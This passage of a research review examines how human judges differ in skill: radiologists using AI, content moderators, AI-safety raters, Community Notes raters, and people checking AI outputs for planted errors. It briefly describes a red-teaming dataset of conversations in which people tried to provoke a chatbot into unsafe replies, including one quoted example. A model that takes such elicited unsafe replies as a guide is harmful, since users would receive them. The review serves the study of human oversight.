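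Years in the job are a worse guide to skill. Among the eight Dutch radiologists, months of experience had almost no correlation with referral rates (0.11) or cancer detection rates (0.06). *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a recent pilot study, found that radiologists with up to ten years in their post caught 72% of cases, while trainees caught 53%. But radiologists who read 101 to 200 cases a week had more false alarms than those who read 20 or fewer (41% against 25%). The pilot made many comparisons and few were significant, so the false-alarm result in particular may be due to chance. Learning probably matters most at the start, which would fit the gap between newcomers and experienced readers in PERFORMS.

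None of these studies assigned caseloads at random. Doctors who are good at reading mammograms may choose to read more of them, and hospitals may give difficult cases to their best doctors.

Feedback is harder still to assess. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases meant to teach readers which features they could safely ignore. Chen and colleagues report in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) that 317 readers who took ordinary tests before and after it recalled significantly fewer women the second time. The study had no comparison group, and the drop could mean that readers had learned to recognise harmless features or had become less willing to recall women in general. By contrast, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* reports that readers whose cancer detection improved after they took part in test sets also raised more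 false alarms, which looks at least partly like a lower threshold for recall.

### Does AI help level the readers?

If AI help did most for the weakest readers, it would matter less who the readers were. Some small studies point that way. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists read 240 scans without an AI assistant and then with it, and the least experienced gained most, although the overall improvement, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was not statistically significant. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* tested two radiologists on lung tumours. The one who had been less accurate alone improved significantly with AI help and the other didn't. (The less accurate of the two had 26 years of experience, against the other's 15.)

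Such results can arise even when nobody has really improved. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will usually do better on a second attempt, with or without AI, while a lucky one will do worse. Yu and colleagues showed this with their 140 radiologists. When they measured baseline skill and the gain from AI on the same cases, each extra point of baseline error was associated with about 0.36 points of extra gain. When they measured skill on one set of cases and the gain on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

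Radiologists differed in how much they gained from AI help. Yu and colleagues scored each judgment by its distance from the right probability on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI help on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. Without help, their average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. The researchers couldn't use years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging or familiarity with AI tools to predict who would benefit. Radiologists expected to gain more because of these traits improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. Those who were more accurate alone generally remained more accurate with AI. AI advice within 20 points of the truth reduced error by 0.7 points on average, while advice more than 80 points out increased it by 17.

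Yu and colleagues reanalysed part of an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), so the two papers are not independent evidence. In the full experiment, 227 radiologists read X-rays with and without the AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. Ground truth was the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, made them slightly more accurate.

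AI help improved judgments when the AI was confident that a patient had no disease, and made them worse when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + radiologist's own log-odds

A perfect reasoner sets b, the weight given to the AI's prediction, at 1 and counts only what the prediction adds to the radiologist's own evidence. The radiologists set b too low. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

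Suppose that pneumonia has a 50% chance before anyone looks, and that the radiologist and the AI each put it at 70% because of the same shadow. The AI's opinion adds no new information, so the answer should stay at 70%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent will go up to 84%, or to 78% if b, the weight given to the AI, is a half. In this model, such double counting can make the AI's advice harmful, while giving the AI too little weight can waste good advice but can't by itself make it harmful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

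The latest version of their paper dates from August 2026, but the AI dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, without explanations. Newer tools may be easier to use well. However, two recent reviews offer little evidence that AI help closes the gap between readers. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which covers a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement from AI help among junior or senior radiologists.

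*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* compared junior and senior doctors who all had AI help. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a doctor reports a fracture when there is one, divided by the odds that they report one when there isn't. When adjusted for the type of scan, the juniors' ratio was about one-eleventh of the seniors', although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a sixtieth to a half. The unadjusted difference was not statistically significant. The AI may have helped the juniors more than the seniors, but it did not make them as accurate.

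## When do content moderators differ by mistake, and when by values?

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules or the law. Fact-checkers decide whether claims are true, and labellers rate text for harm so that developers can train or test AI systems on the ratings. Their mistakes are harder to identify than a radiologist's missed cancer, which a biopsy can reveal, because no test can show that a joke is offensive. If two moderators disagree about the joke, one may have misapplied the rule, or they may have different values.

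Platforms publish little about how accurate individual moderators are. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to describe their moderation staff and report error rates for their automated systems, but not to report accuracy figures for individual moderators. Most of the evidence on individuals comes from researchers who paid people to label the same material.

### Misapplied rules and different readings

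Some moderation decisions have a right answer. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. Someone who files hate speech under the provision on incitement to crime has made a mistake, even though they were right that the post was illegal. Some participants had an AI assistant. When it was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single recommendation. The researchers could measure this only because they had set the right answers in advance. The participants were ordinary users, so their results are weak evidence about professional moderators.

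A rule against "harmful" or "offensive" posts leaves more to moderators' judgment. Two moderators may understand both the post and the rule but disagree about how harmful or offensive a post must be to break it. Signal detection theory can describe this as a difference in threshold, but a platform can't use it to determine which threshold is right.

Social groups, too, sometimes disagree because of a mistake rather than a difference in values. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) points out that only members of the targeted group may recognise coded insults. An outsider who sees nothing wrong with such a post has missed something, as a radiologist might miss a tumour. But outsiders sometimes see more harm than group members do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, though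 they rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did.

Fact-checkers also disagree with one another, though their work seems more objective. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings averaged about 0.62. The researchers also asked 1,128 American laypeople to rate articles from their headlines and opening sentences. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

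That result is about groups, so a typical layperson may not match a professional. Individual laypeople agreed more with the fact-checkers if they knew more about politics, but also if they preferred the Democratic Party. The correlation with party alone can't show whether the fact-checkers' verdicts were correct and Democrats judged these articles better, or whether Democrats merely shared a liberal bias with the fact-checkers.

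### How much of the disagreement is stable?

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that is unusually good for studying individual raters, because so many people rated the same material. In one part of it, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the ratings from the remaining 104, about 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe", and the rest were "unsure".

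Safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would not normally produce such a lopsided result. The experts apparently had a lower threshold for calling something unsafe, or noticed risks that the crowd missed. They also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels partly reflect company policy.

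Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed about 100,000 DICES ratings with a model that gives each rater a personal tendency to say "unsafe" and each conversation its own tendency to attract that verdict. Their estimates imply this breakdown of the variation in ratings:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between conversations | about 32% |
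| Stable differences between raters | about 28% |
| Everything else | about 40% |

Who rated a conversation therefore mattered nearly as much as what the conversation contained. Kahneman and his co-authors would call the 28% level noise and the 40% a combination of pattern noise and occasion noise. About two-fifths of the disagreement between raters thus comes from some raters being consistently stricter than others.

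The way the researchers combined the answers may have increased the share due to raters. Each person answered at least 16 questions about a conversation, and one "yes" to any question about harm, bias or another risk made the verdict "unsafe". So someone who is strict about only one common topic, such as politics, will look strict overall.

### Who disagrees with whom?

A company mostly can't predict how strict someone will be from a questionnaire about age, gender or politics. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI, many of them deliberately borderline. Ten of 13 demographic and psychological measures had a statistically significant relationship with the ratings. For instance, people who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But together these measures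 explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the researchers included interactions between them.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of harmful language. They gave each labeller a personal baseline, so that one unusually strict woman, for example, would not count as evidence that women in general are strict. With these baselines, no trait had a clear effect on its own in two of the datasets. An earlier analysis of one of those two, without personal baselines, had found such effects. Some combinations still mattered. In that same dataset, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Maurer and colleagues conclude that much of the variation comes from individuals' reactions to particular items.

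Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, by contrast, found that gender and race consistently helped to explain polarised ratings in four datasets, including DICES. Their polarisation score is near 0 when ratings cluster around one value and near 1 when they form two equally large clusters. In a simulated example, a misogynistic comment scores 0.62 among all raters, but 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. Ratings are less polarised within each group than overall, so gender explains much of the polarisation.

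The two findings are compatible. If women rate one comment as more toxic than men do, and the reverse is true of another, men and women may have the same average rating even though they disagree about both comments. A company that wants to know whether a group sees something others miss should therefore look at individual comments as well as averages. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that this takes up to 20 raters per comment, far more than the three to five that many datasets have.

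### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement comes from raters' inconsistency rather than their values or knowledge. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, about 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

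A developer might respond by dropping the least consistent raters. In the PluriHarms data, doing so reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so dropping inconsistent raters made the panel stricter. It's unclear whether the stricter panel was better, since a rater who scores nearly everything at 100 will also be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve an AI trained on the ratings.

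### Three reasons to ask a rater

Whether a dissenting rater is wrong depends on why the developer asked for ratings. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under the evidence model, they help the designers learn something, such as a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, their decision counts because of whom they represent, as a legislature's does.

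| Role | What would make a verdict wrong? | Should the developer drop dissenters? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have decided otherwise | Yes, if they differ from the designers too often |
| Evidence about facts | The facts are otherwise | Only if they lack the relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | The panel misrepresents the community | No, their dissent is part of what the developer wants to measure |
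| Authority | No outside standard exists | No, dropping them makes the panel unrepresentative |

One DICES conversation shows the difference. A user says "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Under the extension model, the 35 are mistaken if Google's experts would have called it unsafe. If the raters are providing evidence about facts, the 35 are mistaken if replies like this cause harm, which someone would have to find out. If they are providing evidence about public opinion, the split is the result, and reporting only the majority's answer would lose information. Under the authority model, the majority may settle the matter, but the vote would be unfair if a developer had removed the 35 beforehand.

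The usual quality checks therefore suit some roles better than others. Under the extension model, a developer can compare raters' labels with the designers' own, as OpenAI did when choosing labellers for InstructGPT. Agreement between raters is a reasonable check when they are all trying to work out the same fact, although a lone dissenter may know something the others don't. Coyne advises against both checks when the raters are there to reveal a community's views or to exercise authority. Removing careless raters who answer at random is a separate matter, because it doesn't silence a point of view.

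Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different kinds of questions. Raters might provide evidence about whether a medication dose is correct or whether a community finds a word offensive, apply the designers' preferences on tone, and have the authority to decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Vague instructions mix up these roles. A rater told only to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't know whether to apply company policy, public opinion or personal judgment.

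The authority model is the most contestable of the three, because raters are unelected, paid workers who answer to the company. Coyne replies that organisations can give up some of their power, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. For raters to have authority, they must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company must agree in advance to respect their decisions. Even then, it may be harder to hold anyone responsible for the results than under the extension model, where the company is clearly responsible. A company could also claim that the public had decided while still choosing and correcting the raters itself.

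### Jury learning

A developer who doesn't want the majority to settle every dispute needs another way to combine labellers' ratings. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each labeller in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system then picks matching labellers, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict.

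The make-up of the jury can decide the outcome. In the lynching conversation, 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters said "unsafe". If the model predicts votes at these rates, a jury of nine white and three Black members would cast about 44% of its votes for "unsafe" on average, and a jury of three white and nine Black members would cast about 62%. Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries, and the practitioners' choices changed 14% of the system's classifications.

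Coyne places jury learning under the authority model because it concerns who should decide. But the developer still chooses the jury, and could try different line-ups until one gives the desired answer. Gordon and colleagues argue that any classifier has to favour someone's view when people disagree, and that jury learning makes the choice explicit. Ordinary majority voting also favours whoever is most numerous among the labellers.

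A more basic problem is that the jurors' votes are only predicted. If a verdict has authority because representative people reached it, a prediction of their verdict may not have the same authority. The predictions may also be poor. In the largest dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, each person had labelled about 20 comments on average, which is little evidence when so much depends on how individuals react to particular items. Using demographic traits instead won't help much if they explain as little as they did in PluriHarms. Even so, Li and colleagues found that fitting AI safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of those raters' judgments, though much room for improvement remained.

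### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, also models individuals, but its aim is to find notes that people with different viewpoints consider helpful. Users write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. An algorithm then estimates how much of each rating is due to the rater and how much to the note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater effect + note effect + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

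The rater effect is the person's general leniency, which in signal detection terms is a low threshold for calling notes helpful. The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm infers these viewpoints from which raters give similar ratings to the same notes. The note effect is what remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and it determines whether X shows the note under the post.

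In an invented example, 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1. The overall mean is 0.30, and every rater effect is zero.

| | Helpful votes, 80 raters at +1 | Helpful votes, 20 raters at −1 | Helpful votes, everyone | Note effect | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note B | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.25 | 0.40 |

For note B, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.95 for the larger side and 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15 for the smaller. Note B has more helpful votes overall, but much of its support comes from one side. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X displays notes with a note effect of at least 0.40, so it would show note A but not note B.

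The real algorithm is stricter than this example because it also penalises large estimates, five times as heavily for rater and note effects as for viewpoints. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and treats a note as helpful only when viewpoint can't explain its support.

X also scores the raters. According to its public guide to Community Notes, the algorithm first gives notes a provisional status, then checks how often each person's ratings matched the status the notes ended up with. Only ratings made before the status became visible count, so people can't copy it. The algorithm drops anyone who matched less than about two-thirds of the time, then recalculates the note effects. It also penalises people who rate abusive notes as helpful. Suppose someone has rated 20 notes, but eight never got a clear verdict and don't count. If 9 of the other 12 ratings match, the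 person scores 75% and stays in, but if only 7 match, the score is 58% and their ratings no longer affect the result.

These scores measure agreement with other people, not accuracy. A rater who correctly rejects a false note loses points if both sides like the note. Raters who want to keep their influence also have a reason to guess what others will say instead of giving their own opinion. But a note needs support from both sides to be shown, so the larger side can't easily use its numbers to get the smaller side's raters dropped. Notes that divide the two sides often get no clear verdict, in which case they don't count against anyone.

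Agreement is also an imperfect guide to whether the notes themselves are true. Note B might be entirely accurate and unpopular with one side for that very reason, and X would still hide it. This display rule is defensible, since the algorithm is meant to find notes that a broad range of people consider helpful, and a correction may do little good if half its readers distrust it. But a note's status is therefore weak evidence about who judged the facts correctly, especially on politically divisive subjects.

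Another criticism is that the algorithm places everyone on a single line. Two people at opposite ends may still share a prejudice or an interest, and a note that appeals to both will appear to have broad support. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses a single dimension to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in the ratings for real differences in viewpoint) and expects to add dimensions as it collects more data. This caution was clearly justified early on. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm under the system's original name, reports that in the first data, half the notes had at most four ratings and half the raters had rated at most eight notes.

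## How much do people differ in catching an AI's mistakes?

When content moderators disagree, it may be impossible to prove who is right. Studies of people checking AI often avoid this problem by planting errors or by using cases whose outcome becomes known later. These studies show large differences between people, but several gave each person only a few items. If someone checks four faulty items, one lucky guess raises their score by 25 percentage points. Such a study can therefore reveal almost nothing about individuals, even if it has thousands of participants and reveals a lot about groups.

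### Recognising AI-written text

The widest gap between people is in telling whether a person or an AI wrote an article, a task that only resembles error-checking. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers had no training and never learned which answers were right.

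On the first batch, four people who never used AI, or never used it for writing, flagged 57% of the AI's articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is barely better than guessing. A fifth person, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did well. The five frequent users caught 93% of the AI's articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. These averages give a d′ of about 3.3 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others.

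Luck can't explain the frequent users' success. Even the least successful of them caught 26 of the 30 AI articles, and someone guessing would catch at least that many about three times in 100,000 attempts. But confidence was a poor guide to skill, as the inexperienced group's confidence averaged 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and assumed that people write more grammatically than AI does. The frequent users knew which words AI overuses and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

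Nine people are too few to show how common this skill is. The study also cannot show whether the five learned to recognise AI writing by using AI, or whether attentive readers tend to take up editing work. But Russell and colleagues chose four of the five for their experience before testing them, which suggests that experience is a useful sign of skill.

The five frequent users then judged four more batches, making 300 articles in all. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one, though the best individual made 12 mistakes and the worst made 64. The majority did so well partly because the five relied on different clues. One noticed the names that AI gives to invented people (most articles from two of the models mentioned an Emily or a Sarah), another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third on how well the article flowed. When one of them misjudged an article,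 the others therefore often judged it correctly.

### Trust in AI and missed errors

Experience with AI seems to help people recognise its writing, but a favourable attitude to AI may make them worse at correcting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, but which the researchers had prepared by hand. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions would affect later judgments, and this made no meaningful difference. Only the last seven figures, four wrong and three right, counted towards a person's score.

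People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits. They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that broke the task's definitions. Seven figures are far too few to rank individuals. If everyone were equally skilled, and the four errors were a typing mistake, a wrong year, a wrong category and a broken definition, about 15% of people would still catch all four and about 8% would catch one or none. False alarm rates are even less reliable, because they rest on three figures, one of which only 21% of people recognised as correct.

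The sample is large enough to compare groups. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation. Those with a less favourable attitude missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, although men and people aged 35 to 54 were also somewhat more accurate. The other 1,554 participants, who had not taken the survey, performed much like the more AI-friendly half of those who had. Beck and colleagues think an ordinary online workforce would resemble this group.

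The sceptics also flagged more of the correct figures, so their advantage may come at least partly from a lower threshold for flagging rather than a higher d′. A lower threshold helps on a test where four out of seven figures are wrong, but not in most real review work, where errors are rarer. Suppose that scepticism raises a person's catch rate by 6 percentage points and their false alarm rate by 4. Their accuracy would rise by 1.7 points on a test like this one, but fall by 3.5 points if only one figure in 20 were wrong. Hiring sceptics could still make sense where a missed error does great harm, but it may not produce a more accurate team.

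The design of the task had a similar effect. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure. They flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. They were slightly more accurate than people who only had to flag (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. A manager who compares reviewers should therefore check that flagging an error takes each of them the same effort.

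Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no clear difference to their accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best. The low catch rate for errors of definition fits the second explanation, since a bonus can't help people who don't understand the rule.

Professionals can also trust an AI too much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos ran an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026). Each teacher saw one student's five answers, a list showing which were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had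 given the grade and others that an AI had. Each teacher then graded the work.

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers gave final grades that averaged 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers seem to have read harshness as a sign that the AI was competent, but the evidence for this comes from questions they answered after grading.

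The AI label had a statistically significant effect on teachers under 51 but not older ones, on those with postgraduate degrees but not those with only a first degree, on humanities teachers but not science and technology teachers, and on those who rated their own technological skills highly but not those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". It may be partly due to chance, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups barely differ. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of their estimates for different groups overlap.

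Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment can't identify which teachers are good or bad checkers. It also gave teachers the right answers, which real graders may have to work out. It does show that many professionals leave part of an error in place even when they have the information needed to correct it, whoever made the error.

These results are consistent with the findings on AI-written text. The frequent users in that study knew what AI writing looks like, and people can know this whether or not they trust AI. Familiarity with AI, confidence with technology and a favourable attitude to AI are different things, so an employer who uses one as a substitute for another could pick the wrong people.

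### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer can notice an AI's mistake without changing the final result. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people in Taiwan with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and rated ten aspects of each, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's ratings and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had secretly altered some of the AI's ratings by at least two points. After discarding cases in which the right answer was unclear, they had 26 planted errors.

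The experts had been warned that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the ratings that the AI had got right, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 for the group. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also caught more of the ratings that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too severe (40%), which resembles the Greek teachers' deference to harsh grades.

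The experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of them when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% when the AI was right. Leaving a rating alone is often the correct response to a bad suggestion, since the experts gave their own ratings before they saw the AI's. But in many oversight pipelines the AI's answer stands unless a reviewer changes it, so a doubt the reviewer keeps private has no effect. Even where reviewers give separate ratings, an organisation should also record their disagreement with the AI, because it may point to an error.

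Dong and colleagues report only the group's catch rate. Individual rates would be hard to interpret, because an expert with a true catch rate of 44% could easily catch anywhere from 7 to 16 of the 26 errors by chance. The experts' own ratings are better evidence of individual differences, because each expert gave 120 of them. Before seeing the AI's ratings, the expert closest to the group's consensus differed from it by 0.58 points on average, and the one furthest from it by 1.00. Luck probably doesn't explain all of that gap, but an expert who is further from the consensus isn't necessarily less accurate, especially since the experts agreed with one another only moderately.

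One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI noticed the mistake. Choosing the best of these experts, or taking a vote, would not have helped, because they all had the same gap in their knowledge.

The typical error in the experts' ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's genuine ratings. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because the study had no group that rated the videos twice without seeing the AI's ratings. The researcher who settled the right answers had also seen the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the experts' original opinions as the standard, the improvement was smaller (0.05 to 0.10 points).

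A larger study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people benefit from AI help mainly when the AI is right. The researchers gave more than 420 people questions from nine existing tests, covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. Three to five people answered each question, which is roughly 13 to 22 questions per person. The AI, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, was more accurate than the average individual on all nine tests. On one set of graduate-level science questions, individuals scored 38% and the AI scored 68%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions that the researchers used to test ways of combining the two.

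Xu and colleagues then took questions on which the AI was unsure, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it had got wrong. So people mostly improved by adopting good answers rather than by rejecting bad ones. A reviewer's accuracy with AI help is therefore a poor measure of whether that reviewer will catch the AI's mistakes. To measure that, an organisation should score the reviewer separately on items the AI got wrong.

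These are averages, and a few unusually good individuals could be hidden in them. Finding such people takes many more decisions per person.

### Overruling an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed court records of 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the eastern United States. The cases went to 62 court judges, an average of about 610 each. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and past arrests, and recommended release or detention until trial. It was a simple points system, far less capable than today's AI. The court judges saw its recommendation and could overrule it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those whom it would have detained.

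By law, these court judges were supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A court judge may see little misconduct among released defendants either because they are good at spotting risky defendants or because they detain more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each court judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which removes the effect of how readily the judge detains people.

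Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if they had gone free. The algorithm would have released some of the people whom the court judges detained, so its misconduct rate doesn't appear in the records. The researchers estimated it in three steps:

1. They took all defendants with risk scores up to some cutoff. For each court judge, they worked out what share of this group the court judge had released, and what share of those released had then committed misconduct.
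2. They plotted the two figures against each other, with one point for each court judge, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line shows how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in the group had gone free.
3. An algorithm with that cutoff would release exactly this group, so the result is also the algorithm's misconduct rate. Repeating the process with other cutoffs gave its misconduct rate at other release rates.

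In an invented example, the defendants below a certain cutoff make up 80% of the total. One court judge releases 85% of this group, and 12.5% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 95%, and 13.5% commit misconduct. A straight line through these two results rises by one point of misconduct for every ten points of release, so it reaches 14% when the whole group is released. An algorithm that releases everyone below the cutoff would release 80% of all defendants and have a misconduct rate of 14%. A third judge also releases 80% of all defendants, but not the same ones, and has a misconduct rate of 17%, which is 3 points worse than the algorithm's.

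The method assumes that all the court judges saw similar defendants. This was reasonable here, because cases were assigned almost at random among court judges working similar shifts. The line also has to be roughly right beyond the last points, but the researchers didn't have to extend it far, because many court judges released nearly all of the lower-risk defendants.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the court judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. On average, overruling raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the court judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Random choice would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the estimated rate for all defendants, but the actual rate among those released was 15.9%. So the defendants the court judges detained were, if anything, less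 risky than those they released.

The successful minority was about six people, or ten per cent of 62, and given the margin of error, the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. The estimates for individual court judges are also too imprecise to identify those people reliably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, likewise notes the small sample and treats the evidence on what the better court judges did differently as suggestive.

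Differences in aims could be mistaken for differences in skill. A court judge who worried mainly about violent crime might accept more missed court dates, and would look worse on the combined measure. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by the harm it does, 91% of the court judges still did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate ones tended to be fairer too.

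The better court judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendants. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. This is occasion noise, because the same defendant might have been released on another day.

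It would have been hard to pick out the better court judges from their CVs. Years of experience, a law degree, time as a prosecutor, sex, race and political party had no significant relationship with performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. But this was the only significant result among several traits tested, and the sample was only 62 people, so it could easily be a coincidence.

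### Do the same people stay ahead?

A large gap between two reviewers is useful to an employer only if it lasts. Most of these studies could not check whether it did, because they tested each person only once or on too few items.

| Study | People | Items scored per person | Did the researchers follow individuals over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 5 frequent AI users | 300 | Yes, over five batches |
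| Russell and colleagues | 4 others | 60 | No |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 | 7 | No |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 | 1 | No |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 | 120 ratings, 26 planted errors | No |
| Xu and colleagues | more than 420 | roughly 13–22 | No |
| Angelova and colleagues | 62 | about 610 on average | Yes, earlier against later cases |

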